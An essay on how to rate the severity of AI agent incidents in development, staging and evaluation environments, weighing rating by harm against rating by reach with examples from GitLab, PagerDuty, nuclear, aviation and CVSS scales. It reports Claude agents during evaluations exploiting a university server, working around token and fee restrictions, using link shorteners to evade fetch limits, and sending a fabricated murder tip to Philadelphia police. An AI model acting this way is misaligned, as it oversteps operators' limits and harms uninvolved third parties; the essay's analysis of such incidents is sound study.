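# Should AI agent incidents in development and staging environments count as less severe?

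## Environments, incidents and severity ratings

Software companies run several copies of the system they sell. Programmers write and test changes on some copies, and customers use another, the live one. When something breaks, the company rates the severity of the incident, usually on a scale from 1 (the worst) to 3, 4 or 5, based mostly on how it affected customers. An incident in a copy that no customer uses is therefore rated as minor or not rated at all.

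These ratings usually cover crashed servers, slow pages and leaked data, and more recently AI agents. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, call services or change files. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the US Congress's audit office, adds that agents make decisions in response to changing conditions, so nobody specifies each step in advance. Suppose an agent deletes a database it should not have touched, and the database turns out to be a test copy. Whether the company should call that a minor incident depends on how separate the test copy was from the live system, and on what a severity rating is for.

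### From a programmer's machine to production

Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks an agent to fix a fault in the checkout page. The work begins in a development environment, where programmers write software and first run it, often on their own machine. *Infrastructure Environments*, a page in the public staff handbook of GitLab, a company that makes tools for storing and building code, describes one such environment. It runs on a local machine, only the individual developer has access, and there is no promise that it will stay up. Its database holds "fixture" data, which means invented records for testing. If the shop's agent breaks the checkout page at this point, or wipes the fixture data, one programmer loses some time.

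The programmer's machine is a bigger worry than the test data, because it may also hold other projects, private files and saved logins. Agno, which makes a framework for building agents, has a setting that restricts an agent's file operations to one directory. But Agno's *Coding Agents* warns that the process still inherits the host machine's environment, network access and operating-system permissions, and the company advises running untrusted code in a container, a virtual machine or a remote sandbox (a closed-off system). An agent "in development" can therefore have much the same access as the programmer who started it.

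The agent also needs credentials to submit its work. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system. Sim, a product for running coding agents, offers a mode in which the agent works inside a disposable sandbox and never touches the programmer's machine. The user still has to supply a key for the model provider and a token for GitHub, the site where the code is stored. The token must have permission to copy the code, upload changes and open a pull request, which is a proposed change that a person reviews before merging it. The sandbox protects the programmer's machine and the review protects the main version of the code, but the token gives the agent access to a real repository from the start.

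Once a reviewer accepts the fix, it moves to a staging environment, where engineers test changes on a copy of the live system before release. GitLab builds staging from the same configuration files as production, with the same layout and components, and sends new code there at least every few hours. The staging database is a snapshot of the live one, with pseudonyms replacing identifying details. If the agent's change breaks staging, engineers cannot test and releases have to wait, but shoppers notice nothing.

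The next environment is production, the live system that serves real users and holds real data. GitLab first releases a change to a "canary" stage, a part of production that reaches a limited number of users, so that a bad change hurts few people before someone catches it. It then releases the change to everyone. If the checkout page fails in production, customers cannot pay and the shop loses sales. If the shop loses the production database, it also loses customers' orders.

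The type of environment usually indicates who an incident could harm, but it is a less reliable guide when development or staging systems hold live data. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards institute, recommends test or dummy data for everything before production. An organisation that uses live data there anyway should approve, document and control that use, and should protect the environment at the same level as the data in it.

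The rule matters because staging copies often contain real data. GitLab's *Staging Ref environment* describes a second staging system, which the company set up partly because its main one "has customer data" and so could not be opened to more engineers. Pseudonymizing the data evidently did not remove the concern. The harm also depends on what an agent does with such a copy. Deleting it does not harm customers, since the originals are still in production, but sending it to an outsider could harm them as much as a leak from the live database.

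A company also has to build the separation between its test and live systems. Tenable's *SEPARATE TEST ENVIRONMENTS*, which reproduces an item from the NIST catalogue, calls for enough isolation to ensure that activity in the test environment does not affect the live one and that live information does not accidentally end up in the test system. Many real setups fall short of this standard. For example, code that has not yet reached production can connect to a production database if someone has configured it to.

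An environment's name can also be misleading. GitLab's server at dev.gitlab.org builds the official versions of the company's software and controls their publication. In its handbook, GitLab calls the server a critical piece of infrastructure and asks staff not to refer to it as "dev". Recording the environment as "dev" in an incident report would badly understate what an agent could do there.

### Evaluation environments

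An evaluation environment is a system for testing what a model can or will do, usually with the intention that it has no connection to the outside world. In staging, engineers test the software itself, such as a new checkout page that an agent wrote. In an evaluation, the checkout page may be there only so that testers can see what the model does with it, and they may be deliberately trying to provoke bad conduct. An agent that breaks into a decoy server during such a test may have broken no rules, but it has gone outside the test if it reaches a server belonging to an uninvolved third party.

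Evaluations and staging systems also tend to involve different models. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, reports on federal guidance for organisations that train and evaluate agents ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI). The guidance focuses particularly on unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. An agent on a shop's staging system, by contrast, is usually a finished product that may be running in production a week later. Misconduct in an evaluation may therefore be weaker evidence of how customers' agents will behave, though evaluators have more reason to keep it contained.

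*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which is voluntary guidance, advises evaluators to restrict an agent's network access, where possible to a list of approved destinations, and to route any access it needs through a monitored gateway. It also advises them to design security on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls the document the US government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on sandboxes for model tests. Evaluation environments, like staging environments, are designed to be isolated, but that isolation may not hold in practice.

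### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Engineers use "incident" fairly broadly. GitLab's *Incident Management* defines incidents as abnormal conditions that require human intervention and cause, or may cause, degraded service or an outage. Official definitions for AI vary more. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for potential danger. Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026) also requires harm in its working definition of an AI-induced incident. By contrast, NIST, NSA and CISA count significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's controls, whether or not they affect outsiders.

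For agents, a broad sense of "incident" is more useful, because a narrow one would settle the severity question by definition. An incident here is an event in which an agent causes damage or oversteps the limits its operator set. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. A near miss is an event that caused no serious harm but easily could have.

The shop provides an example of each. A password for the production database, left in a file on the staging system where the agent can read it, is a hazard that may remain for months. Then the agent, told to work only on staging, uses the password and sends a command to delete the live order table. The command fails because the table happens to be locked, and no order is lost. If the table is unlocked, the orders are gone and everyone agrees that there has been an incident.

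GitLab might classify the failed command differently from NIST, NSA and CISA. GitLab defines a near miss as an unplanned event that could have caused an incident and did not, so the command is a near miss because the table was locked. For NIST, NSA and CISA, the event looks like a full incident because the agent had already overstepped a control, and a near miss would be an event that stopped short of that. An event involving an agent can therefore be both an incident when judged by the agent's conduct and a near miss when judged by the harm.

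### Severity and urgency

Severity is how serious an incident is. Urgency, which many companies call priority, is how soon someone has to deal with it. Atlassian's *Understanding incident severity levels*, a guide from a maker of workplace software, gives examples of incidents that rate high on one and low on the other. A typo in the headline of a company's homepage has low severity because it doesn't stop anyone from using the site, but the company may want it fixed within minutes. A crash that affects 0.05% of an app's users is severe for those users, but it may wait behind problems that affect more people.

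In staging, the urgency of an incident often differs from its severity. An outage the night before a release is urgent even if no customer ever hears of it. If an agent wipes a staging database against instructions, the repair may not be urgent, because a script can rebuild the database overnight. "It can wait until Monday" is then a fair judgment of urgency, but people easily mistake it for a judgment of severity.

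Some scoring systems count urgency toward severity by design. Checkly's *Incident Assessment & Severity Guide for Engineering Teams*, from a company that sells monitoring software, gives one to three points for each of five factors: users affected, loss of functionality, business impact, urgency, and whether a workaround exists. A total of 12 or more makes a SEV1, the top level. The same deletion would score higher the night before a release than two weeks earlier. However badly the agent behaved, an event that affects almost no users and has no business impact can't be a SEV1, because it gets one point for each of those factors and so can't score above 11.

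### The ordinary severity ladder

PagerDuty's *Severity Levels* is a typical published ladder, from a company whose software alerts engineers on call. In shortened form it runs as follows.

| Level | What puts an event there | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| SEV-1 | A critical failure that affects a large number of customers, or a security hole that exposes customer data | Major incident response; the company informs the public |
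| SEV-2 | A critical problem that affects many customers' ability to use the product | Major incident response |
| SEV-3 | A stability problem or minor trouble for customers, including faults likely to become a SEV-2 | High-urgency call to the team responsible |
| SEV-4 | A minor problem that needs action, while customers can still use the product | Low-urgency call to the team |
| SEV-5 | A cosmetic fault or a bug, while customers can still use the product | A ticket for the system's owner |

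The wiped staging database rates SEV-4 or SEV-5 on this scale because the criterion is customer impact, and there was none. The rating doesn't depend on a judgment that staging is unimportant. PagerDuty encourages companies to make their definitions more exact, usually by stating a percentage of users or accounts affected. For an event that stays inside staging, that percentage is zero whatever the agent did.

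Other companies' severity scales have different numbers of levels but follow much the same logic. Splunk's *Incident Severity Levels 1-5 Explained* ties severity to an event's effect on a company's ability to serve its clients. GitLab's *Data Team Incident Management* is unusual in explicitly mentioning development and staging. It rates poor performance in those environments as Sev3 on a four-level scale, and failed production data pipelines as Sev1. The Sev3 entry covers slowness but not an agent that deletes something it was told to leave alone, so whoever reports such an incident has to choose a severity without guidance.

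These severity scales leave some room for risk as well as harm. PagerDuty rates a vulnerability that exposes customer data as a SEV-1 as soon as the company learns of it, and a service that is one failure away from an outage as a SEV-3 while it is still running. Staff who cannot decide between two levels must pick the higher. GitLab counts damage to either the company or its customers, and lists suspected unauthorised access to sensitive internal systems under its second-highest level. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, has responders consider "blast radius", the extent of what an event could affect, alongside customer impact. An agent that picked up a production password in staging could qualify for a high rating on several of these grounds. But someone would first have to investigate what the password gave access to, and they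 have little reason to do so when the event is labelled "staging, no customers affected".

The rating then affects whether anyone reviews the incident. GitLab requires a review after every incident at its top two severity levels and makes it optional for the rest. Skipping the review makes sense for a failed disk. But if an agent ignored an instruction, a low rating can mean that nobody finds out why and the agent stays in use.

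People who choose different numbers disagree about whether a rating should record the harm done, the harm risked, or what the company learned about the agent. Rating by harm bases severity on the damage that occurred, so the wiped staging database stays near the bottom. Rating by reach bases it on what the agent could have damaged with the access it had, which in the shop's case depends on whether the agent could get the production password. Rating by conduct bases it on what the agent's behaviour shows about how it will act elsewhere, judged mainly by what its instructions were and what it did about them.

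## The view that severity should follow the harm done

Most companies already rate incidents by harm. The argument for doing so is that a company has a limited number of engineers and uses severity ratings to decide what work they should drop and whom to wake. Suppose an online shop's checkout page fails on the same evening that an agent wipes the staging database. If the company rates both incidents SEV-1, the two engineers on call have to work out for themselves which to fix first. If it rates the wiped database SEV-4, they know to fix the checkout page first.

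tianpan.co's *The AI Incident Severity Taxonomy*, a post on an engineering blog, applies this reasoning to AI systems. Its test is whether the output caused harm, confusion or a loss of trust for a real user. If it didn't, the failure may be worth recording, but "it's not a pager event", which means that nobody should get out of bed for it. The post's examples of internal failures are fairly tame, however. In one, the share of relevant results from a search component falls from 94% to 88%. None involves an agent that did something against instructions. The post also treats internal failures as early signs of trouble that users will notice later, so it supports rating them low but not forgetting them.

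The next premise is that test systems exist so that software can fail without doing much harm. If an agent deletes the order table in staging, the shop only has to rebuild it, and learns not to give the agent the same access in production. Rating the deletion as if it had happened in production would treat a useful discovery as a disaster. It would also make the shop's record look worse than that of a competitor that skips staging and whose agents have not yet failed in production.

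Evaluations depend even more on failure. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, uses safety tests to decide whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards to ship with it and what further safety training it needs. The tests can inform those decisions only if a model that is inclined to misbehave does so where testers can see it. Anthropic also reduces the safeguards for outside cybersecurity testers so that they can measure a model's abilities accurately, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Misconduct that stays inside such a test is a test result, and it would be odd to record every instance as a serious incident.

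Damage to a test system is also usually easy to undo. The tianpan.co post separates reversible failures, where the damage stops once someone fixes the cause, from compounding ones, where it builds up. A failure can be reversible by that definition even if the harm already done is permanent. When an agent wipes a staging database, the harm itself can be undone, because a script can restore what was deleted. This is not true if the database held something that exists nowhere else, such as test cases that engineers wrote by hand over several months and never backed up. The company would then have lost real work, and a severity rating based on harm would count that loss.

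### Alarm fatigue and the freedom to test

People who receive many alarms that don't matter start to ignore even the ones that do, which is called alarm fatigue. If every wrong deletion in staging sets off a major response, staff will soon treat the response as a formality and may do the same when the deletion is in production.

Anthropic had roughly this kind of problem in 2026 with its training environments, the practice tasks a model learns from. Automated monitors flagged environments that were broken or let the model cheat, and a person then had to judge each one. By spring, Anthropic was building environments faster than it could vet them, and faults were appearing faster than it could fix them. Reviewers dismissed some flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

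Anthropic does not attribute these mistakes to fatigue, and the reviewers may have misjudged the cases. The company responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and working to make the flags more precise. The episode supports reducing false alarms, but it does little to justify rating real faults as less severe, because the flags on those flawed environments were correct.

High severity ratings may also discourage testing. If a failed test leads to an investigation, a report to management and a halt in the work, teams have a reason to run fewer or easier tests. Anthropic, for example, paused external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly paused internal ones, after models under test had reached real outside systems. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The pauses were probably justified, because the events were serious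 and the company used the time to add monitoring. But a company that paused work every time an agent wiped a staging copy would hardly test at all.

The strength of this argument depends on what happens after an incident is rated high. Testers may stop reporting incidents if they fear that a high rating will stop a release, but they have little to fear if it leads only to a two-hour review that blames nobody.

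Together these premises support a low rating for an event that harmed nobody, but not for every event that starts in a test environment. If the shop's staging agent sends wrong invoices to 10,000 real customers, rating by harm puts the event near the top of the scale.

### Anthropic's report of October 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a group of cases that test this view well. The agents were working on evaluations and internal tasks, but they acted on real websites that belonged to other people.

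Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) sorts the behaviour into four categories. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Rijo reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) that the server belonged to a university and that one of the fees was for querying a state agency's database.

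Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). When Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic said it was changing Claude's training to make this less likely.

Anthropic wrote that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact", which is a judgment of harm. It also called the behaviours "significantly less severe from an alignment and security perspective" than the incidents it had disclosed in July and September, in which models broke into other organisations' systems. That judgment covers conduct as well as harm, because alignment is the extent to which a model's conduct matches what its developers intend.

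The outcomes others have reported fit the first judgment. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, relays a *New York Times* report that Claude filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form and that none was processed. But as Rijo points out, Anthropic did not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it had reviewed or the share of runs in which the behaviour appeared, so readers can't tell whether it occurred in one run in a hundred or one in a million. Anthropic was also still scanning a much larger pool of lower-risk transcripts.

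The company used severity to decide the order of its search. It began in July with cybersecurity evaluations, then widened the review to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Staff looked first for incidents as severe as the earlier ones, found none, and then looked for milder cases. This is sensible triage, but it means the people affected by the milder cases are likely to hear last.

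Anthropic called the impact minimal but still switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It said access would stay off until it had confirmed that its new monitoring tools catch such behaviour reliably, although the tools had already blocked every case in the report. The measure limits the company's testing, since some of these evaluations deliberately give Claude internet access to grade it on real-world tasks.

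A defender of rating by harm can explain this by treating severity and response as separate decisions. A fault that does little damage each time may still deserve a fix that takes a lot of work if it could recur across thousands of runs. But this explanation weakens the argument from scarce attention. If ratings are meant to direct people's effort, and Anthropic put this much effort into cases with minimal harm, then something other than past harm guided its decision, most likely the prospect that the next form or server would matter more. A company that rates strictly by harm needs another way to draw attention to such events.

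### The false police tip

One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia Police Department. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the fullest account. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", which meant thinking up something a visitor might do on a page and then doing it. One page was on the department's unsolved-murders website, which has a form for sending in tips.

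At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026 the model submitted an entirely invented tip. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote. It claimed to recall someone matching the description near the street named on the page. It asked the police to make contact if this was relevant but, according to Stan, left no name or contact details.

The instructions barred the model from buying anything, logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data or submitting anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms, so the model broke a rule only if a made-up murder tip counts as "destructive". Most people given the same list would have known not to send one, but Anthropic bears some of the responsibility for leaving that out of the list.

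The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Police officials did not explain why. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the department on 7 October. The police had not known about the tip until then. Fortune reports that they searched the website's tip records and found it. On 9 October Anthropic published its report and the department issued a press release.

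Judged by harm, the tip belongs near the bottom of any severity scale. No detective followed it up, and nobody came under suspicion because of it. It took up some police staff time in October, when the department searched its records and, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026), met Anthropic's representatives. Supporters of rating incidents by reach would object that a spam filter outside Anthropic's control kept the harm low.

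In the statement that ABC News quotes, the department said that the city took the incident very seriously and that Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards. It wrote that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers", and it called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Much of this complaint is that the city did not know what had happened on its own website, and a rating based on the tip's effects would leave that out.

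### When the harm is still unknown

Rating an event by its harm requires knowing the harm, and for most of this period nobody at Anthropic did. The company did not notice the tip until 28 September. After that, staff could presumably see from the transcript, the log of what the model wrote and did, that it had submitted the form. But they could not learn from the transcript whether a detective had read the tip, because that information was in the police's records. A "minimal" rating on 28 September would have been a guess, even though it would have turned out to be right.

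First accounts of an incident can also be wrong. In July Anthropic described its more serious incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it withdrew that description and disclosed another incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

The usual reply is that responders can rate severity provisionally. They set a level based on what they know, choose the higher of two levels when in doubt, as PagerDuty tells its staff to do, and change the rating when they learn more. This works well for a wiped staging database. The company owns all the systems involved, so an engineer can often confirm fairly quickly that production is intact and no data has left the company.

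Rating severity by harm works less well when an agent has sent something to an outsider. The organization can't check a stranger's inbox or a government database to see what happened to the message. It can still rate by harm, but it should not record "no known harm" as "no harm" until somebody has asked the recipient. In the Philadelphia case, asking would not have taken long, because the police were able to say what had happened to the tip within days of Anthropic telling them about it.

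Provisional ratings also depend on someone continuing to investigate, and a low first rating gives people a reason to stop. A company can avoid this problem by leaving an event unrated, or keeping its higher rating, until someone has checked for outside effects.

### The company as judge of its own incidents

The company that rates an incident's severity often isn't the party harmed. Anthropic called the impact minimal, and Rijo notes that it also made the product, investigated the incident and wrote the report. The police, who had received the tip, described the event quite differently.

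Ordinary severity scales add to the problem because they focus on customers. The Philadelphia police received the tip as members of the public, not customers, so a scale based on the percentage of customers affected would have scored it zero even if detectives had spent a week on it.

A company can easily correct that fault by counting harm to anyone when it rates incidents by harm. It can also tell the people affected and ask them how bad the incident was. Stan reports that after Anthropic briefed the White House, US officials said AI companies must notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models. Notification gives outsiders a chance to dispute a rating. The public has no such chance in this case, because Anthropic withheld the names of most of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

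A company can bring in an outside investigator for serious incidents. Anthropic did this for the break-ins it disclosed in July and September, signing an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR gets access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks. An investigation on that scale would be excessive for a form that went to spam, so companies will keep rating most small events themselves.

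Self-rating is also a problem, and probably a greater one, when severity is rated by reach or conduct. The Philadelphia police could check the harm themselves by looking through their tip records, but they depended on Anthropic to learn what instructions the model had, what other systems it could have reached and how it behaved on other websites. Outsiders can therefore dispute a rating of harm more easily than a rating of reach or conduct, provided the company tells them there was an incident.

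## The view that severity should follow what the agent could have damaged

Rating by harm makes severity depend partly on luck. Suppose the online shop tells two agents working in staging to clear out old test records. Both instead run the same command, which deletes a whole database. The first agent's token opens only the staging database, while the second agent's token also opens two production databases. The command deletes whichever database the hosting service lists first, which for the second agent happens to be staging.

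In both cases the shop loses a staging database and spends a morning rebuilding it, so rating by harm puts both events at the same low level. Supporters of rating by reach think this is a mistake, because production was safe whatever the agent did with the narrow token, but with the wide token it escaped damage because of the order of a list. Nobody had chosen that order with safety in mind, so a severity rating shouldn't depend on it if the shop uses the rating to judge how worried to be.

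Someone who favors rating by harm can agree about the danger and still rate both events low. The wide token is a hazard, and the shop can open a separate, urgent ticket to replace it. This works if somebody notices the token, which is less likely when nobody reviews low-rated events.

A near miss can warn of a fatal accident, as one did in aviation in 1974. On 1 December that year, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Investigators found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Judged by harm alone, that earlier flight was an ordinary landing. The airline told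 its own pilots about the mistake, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

### Calculating the expected loss

One way to put a number on potential harm is to calculate the expected loss. For each asset the agent could reach, multiply the probability of damage (p) by the loss that the damage would cause (L), then add up the results:

Expected loss = Σ pᵢ × Lᵢ

The table applies this to the two agents, with invented figures. The figures are based on the assumption that the hosting service usually lists the most recently used database first, so the command will probably affect staging.

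| Database | Loss if deleted | Probability, narrow token | Expected loss, narrow token | Probability, wide token | Expected loss, wide token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staging | $2,000 | 1.00 | $2,000 | 0.90 | $1,800 |
| Production orders | $500,000 | 0 | $0 | 0.06 | $30,000 |
| Production customer accounts | $1,500,000 | 0 | $0 | 0.04 | $60,000 |
| Total | | | $2,000 | | $91,800 |

Both events cost the shop $2,000, but the expected loss is about 46 times higher with the wide token. The expected loss is the better guide to future losses if the shop changes nothing. If agents repeated the mistake 100 times, the shop could expect to lose about $200,000 with narrow tokens and $9.2 million with wide ones.

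The result depends heavily on probabilities that nobody at the shop really knows. If the chance of hitting production were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10, the expected loss with the wide token would fall to about $2,900, and the two events would look about equally severe. The formula also treats each loss as separate from the others. Losing a production database costs much less if the backups survive, so listing the database and its backups in separate rows understates the danger of a token that opens both.

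An engineer can look up what a token gives access to, which is much easier than estimating probabilities directly. Raters using the nuclear and aviation scales take a similar approach by looking at which safeguards were still in place.

### Nuclear events with no release

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) manages the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and Levels 4 to 7 are "accidents", and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Events with no safety significance are rated Level 0.

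Many nuclear events are failures of equipment or procedure that hurt nobody. According to the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), if raters looked only at the harm done, these events would all get the lowest rating and the public could not tell the worrying ones from the trivial ones. So raters consider three things: harm to people and the environment, damage to radiological barriers inside the facility, and any weakening of "defence in depth", the layers of protection that prevent or limit accidents. They give each a level, and the highest becomes the event's rating.

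To rate defence in depth at research reactors and several other kinds of facility, raters first work out the worst that could happen if every safety provision failed. They then count the independent layers of protection that remained. They can raise the rating by one level for wider problems, such as a poor safety culture.

If the shop rated incidents this way, the deletion with the narrow token would stay near the bottom of the scale, because it could have damaged only staging even if everything else had failed. The deletion with the wide token would rate much higher, because the shop had designed nothing to keep the command from reaching production.

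INES limits how much potential damage can raise a rating. An event with no actual consequences can't rate above Level 3, and it can reach Level 3 only if a complete failure of the safeguards could have caused an accident at Level 5 or higher. A single death from radiation is Level 4, so a near miss always ranks below a fatal accident, however close it came. A software company could copy this rule by capping agent incidents that caused no harm at SEV-2.

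### Near misses in aviation

Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020), aviation authorities score the risk of an occurrence "and not its actual outcome". They identify the worst accident that was likely to follow and rate its severity with a letter, up to X for one that could kill more than 100 people. Then they assess how close the occurrence came to that accident.

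To do this, they add up the weights of the barrier that stopped the event and any barriers that remained after it. A working warning system has a weight of 3. The last barrier, which includes luck ("providence" in the regulation), has a weight of 1. A table converts the total into a digit from 0 to 9, where 0 means the accident happened.

Suppose two large airliners nearly collide and only luck keeps them apart. The total is 1 and the score is X1. If a warning system had prevented the collision, and late recovery or luck could still have prevented it had the system failed, the total would be 5 and the score X3. The regulation also assigns each score a number so that authorities can add up occurrences. X1 counts as 100,000 and X3 as 1,000, so the near miss in which only luck prevented a collision counts 100 times as much.

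An X1 also counts as much as an actual collision in the class for 2 to 19 deaths. A harmless event would never rank that high on INES, probably because the two scales have different purposes. INES exists to explain events to the public, who might reasonably object if a harmless event outranked a death. The European scheme helps authorities decide where to direct safety work, and for that purpose a near miss between two full airliners may deserve as much attention as a small crash. Software companies tend to use one severity number for both purposes.

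Aviation also collects near misses without rating them as disasters. After the TWA crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked NASA to run a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive reporting system, independent of the regulator. It opened in April 1976 and has received more than 2.3 million reports, which have led NASA to send over 8,150 alerts to organisations that could act on them. Analysts remove anything that could identify the person reporting, and the FAA offers people who report some protection from fines and action against their licences, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*.

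This partly answers the worry that high ratings would make testers hide incidents. An engineer who finds that an agent held a production token in staging is more likely to say so if the report can't hurt her. It also shows that a near miss can be useful to other organisations whatever its rating. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, propose that a near miss should be grounds for an international alert if it reveals a poorly controlled risk that other developers share. They would not wait for confirmed harm when somebody copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of a developer's systems. The developer is unlikely to see what happens to the copy, so by the time anyone confirms harm it may be too late to intervene.

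### Heinrich's ratio

Safety managers often justify their attention to near misses with a ratio from H. W. Heinrich's *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). Heinrich analysed about 50,000 workplace incidents and concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents with no injury (Yorio and Moore, 2018, *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*). He drew the ratio as a triangle and taught that if a company had fewer accidents, its severe injuries would fall in proportion. If the same were true of agents, every careless deletion in staging would be worth investigating.

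The ratio is poorly supported. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, reports that nobody has been able to find the original data, and that even the co-author of the book's fifth edition had to rely on earlier editions. Manuele also rejects the inference that reducing accidents will reduce severe injuries proportionally. Severe injuries often happen without any minor ones first, so a company can reduce small accidents without addressing the causes of large ones.

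Yorio and Moore tested part of the theory on more than 25,000 US mining establishments between 2000 and 2012. They examined whether the number of incidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there the next. Mines with more of the lesser incidents were more likely to have a later death, and the link was stronger for more serious incidents, which fits the triangle. But whether the data formed a triangle depended on how the researchers divided incidents by severity. The study is decent evidence that lesser incidents can be a warning, but it doesn't support a fixed ratio. The correlation also can't establish that preventing the lesser incidents would prevent the deaths.

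The mining data also included only certain kinds of harmless incidents. US mines must report some events that could easily kill someone, even if nobody gets hurt, including unplanned roof falls, gas or dust explosions, and hoisting equipment failures. The closest equivalent for agents would be a list of deletions that could have hit production, and most mistakes in staging would not be on it.

### What CVSS 4.0 counts

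The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use, from 0 to 10. It doesn't rate incidents, but it raises the same question of how much a flaw matters on an unimportant machine. Both sides of the argument can find support in it.

A company can lower a flaw's published severity score to suit its own systems. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), from the non-profit that owns the standard, lets users mark a system's requirements for confidentiality, integrity and availability as Low if a loss would do only limited damage. If the machine sits on an isolated network, users can also lower the score of a flaw that attackers would normally exploit over the internet. The shop's staging database, with its invented records and overnight rebuild, would qualify for a lower score. Much the same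 reasoning puts staging incidents at SEV-4.

The discount isn't automatic, however, because CVSS treats a system's requirements as High if nobody has assessed them. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) adds that any system storing unencrypted login credentials should have a High confidentiality requirement, even if the credentials are only embedded in a script. A staging server with a production password in an unencrypted file would therefore lose part of its discount.

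CVSS also counts damage to "subsequent systems", meaning systems other than the one with the flaw. In one of FIRST's examples, a flaw in a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs inside a real one) lets an attacker delete files on the real computer, and the score includes the harm to both. By the same logic, a fault in staging that gives access to production should count as a production problem too.

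FIRST tells analysts to follow such a chain only as far as a reasonable outcome that they are confident an attacker could achieve. Suppose a web server leaks its administrator's password. If the analyst doesn't know whether the attacker has anywhere to use it, the score covers only the leak. If the attacker already has an ordinary account on the machine and can log in as the administrator, the score covers everything an administrator could do. A company could treat agent incidents similarly. If an agent read a production password but had no connection to production, the score would cover only the exposed password. If it did have a connection, the score would also cover the orders it could have deleted.

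The comparison with CVSS is weaker on probability, because CVSS assumes an attacker who knows about the flaw and wants to use it. An agent clearing out test records usually isn't trying to reach production, so a CVSS-style score may overstate the danger from a careless agent.

### Speculation and inflated ratings

When the shop rates an incident by reach, it can check which databases the token opened, what the command would have done to each one, and whether backups existed. It can't check how likely the damage was, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the list had been in a different order, and critics say this makes the rating speculative. *Addressing AI Harms Is Not Just an Ethics Problem* (Wallace and Burnett), a paper from the incident-software company RadarFirst, describes a type of incident record that covers what could have happened, how plausible it was and what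 stopped it. If the shop kept such a record for the wide token, another engineer could check most of it and argue about the rest.

A related worry is that people can make almost any incident seem severe by imagining what it could have led to. Suppose an agent renames the wrong file on a programmer's laptop. The laptop holds a saved login that might open production, where customers' home addresses are stored. If that makes the renamed file a SEV-1, almost every incident would be a SEV-1, and responders would develop alarm fatigue.

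CVSS handles this with a "reasonable worst case", which FIRST defines as what remains after analysts discount unlikely paths to very large harm. An experienced analyst should be able to foresee it, and it should require a response from a security team. The renamed file fails this test because the agent would have had to find the login, use it and copy the addresses, and it had shown no sign of doing any of these. The deletion with the wide token passes because the harm required only a different list order.

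Analysts will still disagree about cases in between, and some ratings do get inflated. FIRST acknowledges concerns that many CVSS base scores are too high, and in version 4.0 it let evidence about real attacks lower them further. A company that rates incidents by what the agent could have damaged should expect similar complaints, and probably needs either a firm cap like the one in INES or someone with the authority to lower ratings.

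### When the fault is in the access

The two agents in the shop did the same thing, but an engineer had decided to give one of them a production token. Rating that agent's deletion as much more severe can look like blaming it for the engineer's mistake.

Manuele makes a similar complaint about Heinrich, who attributed 88% of industrial accidents to the unsafe acts of workers. Manuele reviewed more than 1,700 investigation reports and concluded that most problems lie in the system of work, which management controls. Companies that stop at the worker's error tend to retrain the worker and leave the system as it was. The shop could make the same mistake by switching models and giving the new one the same token.

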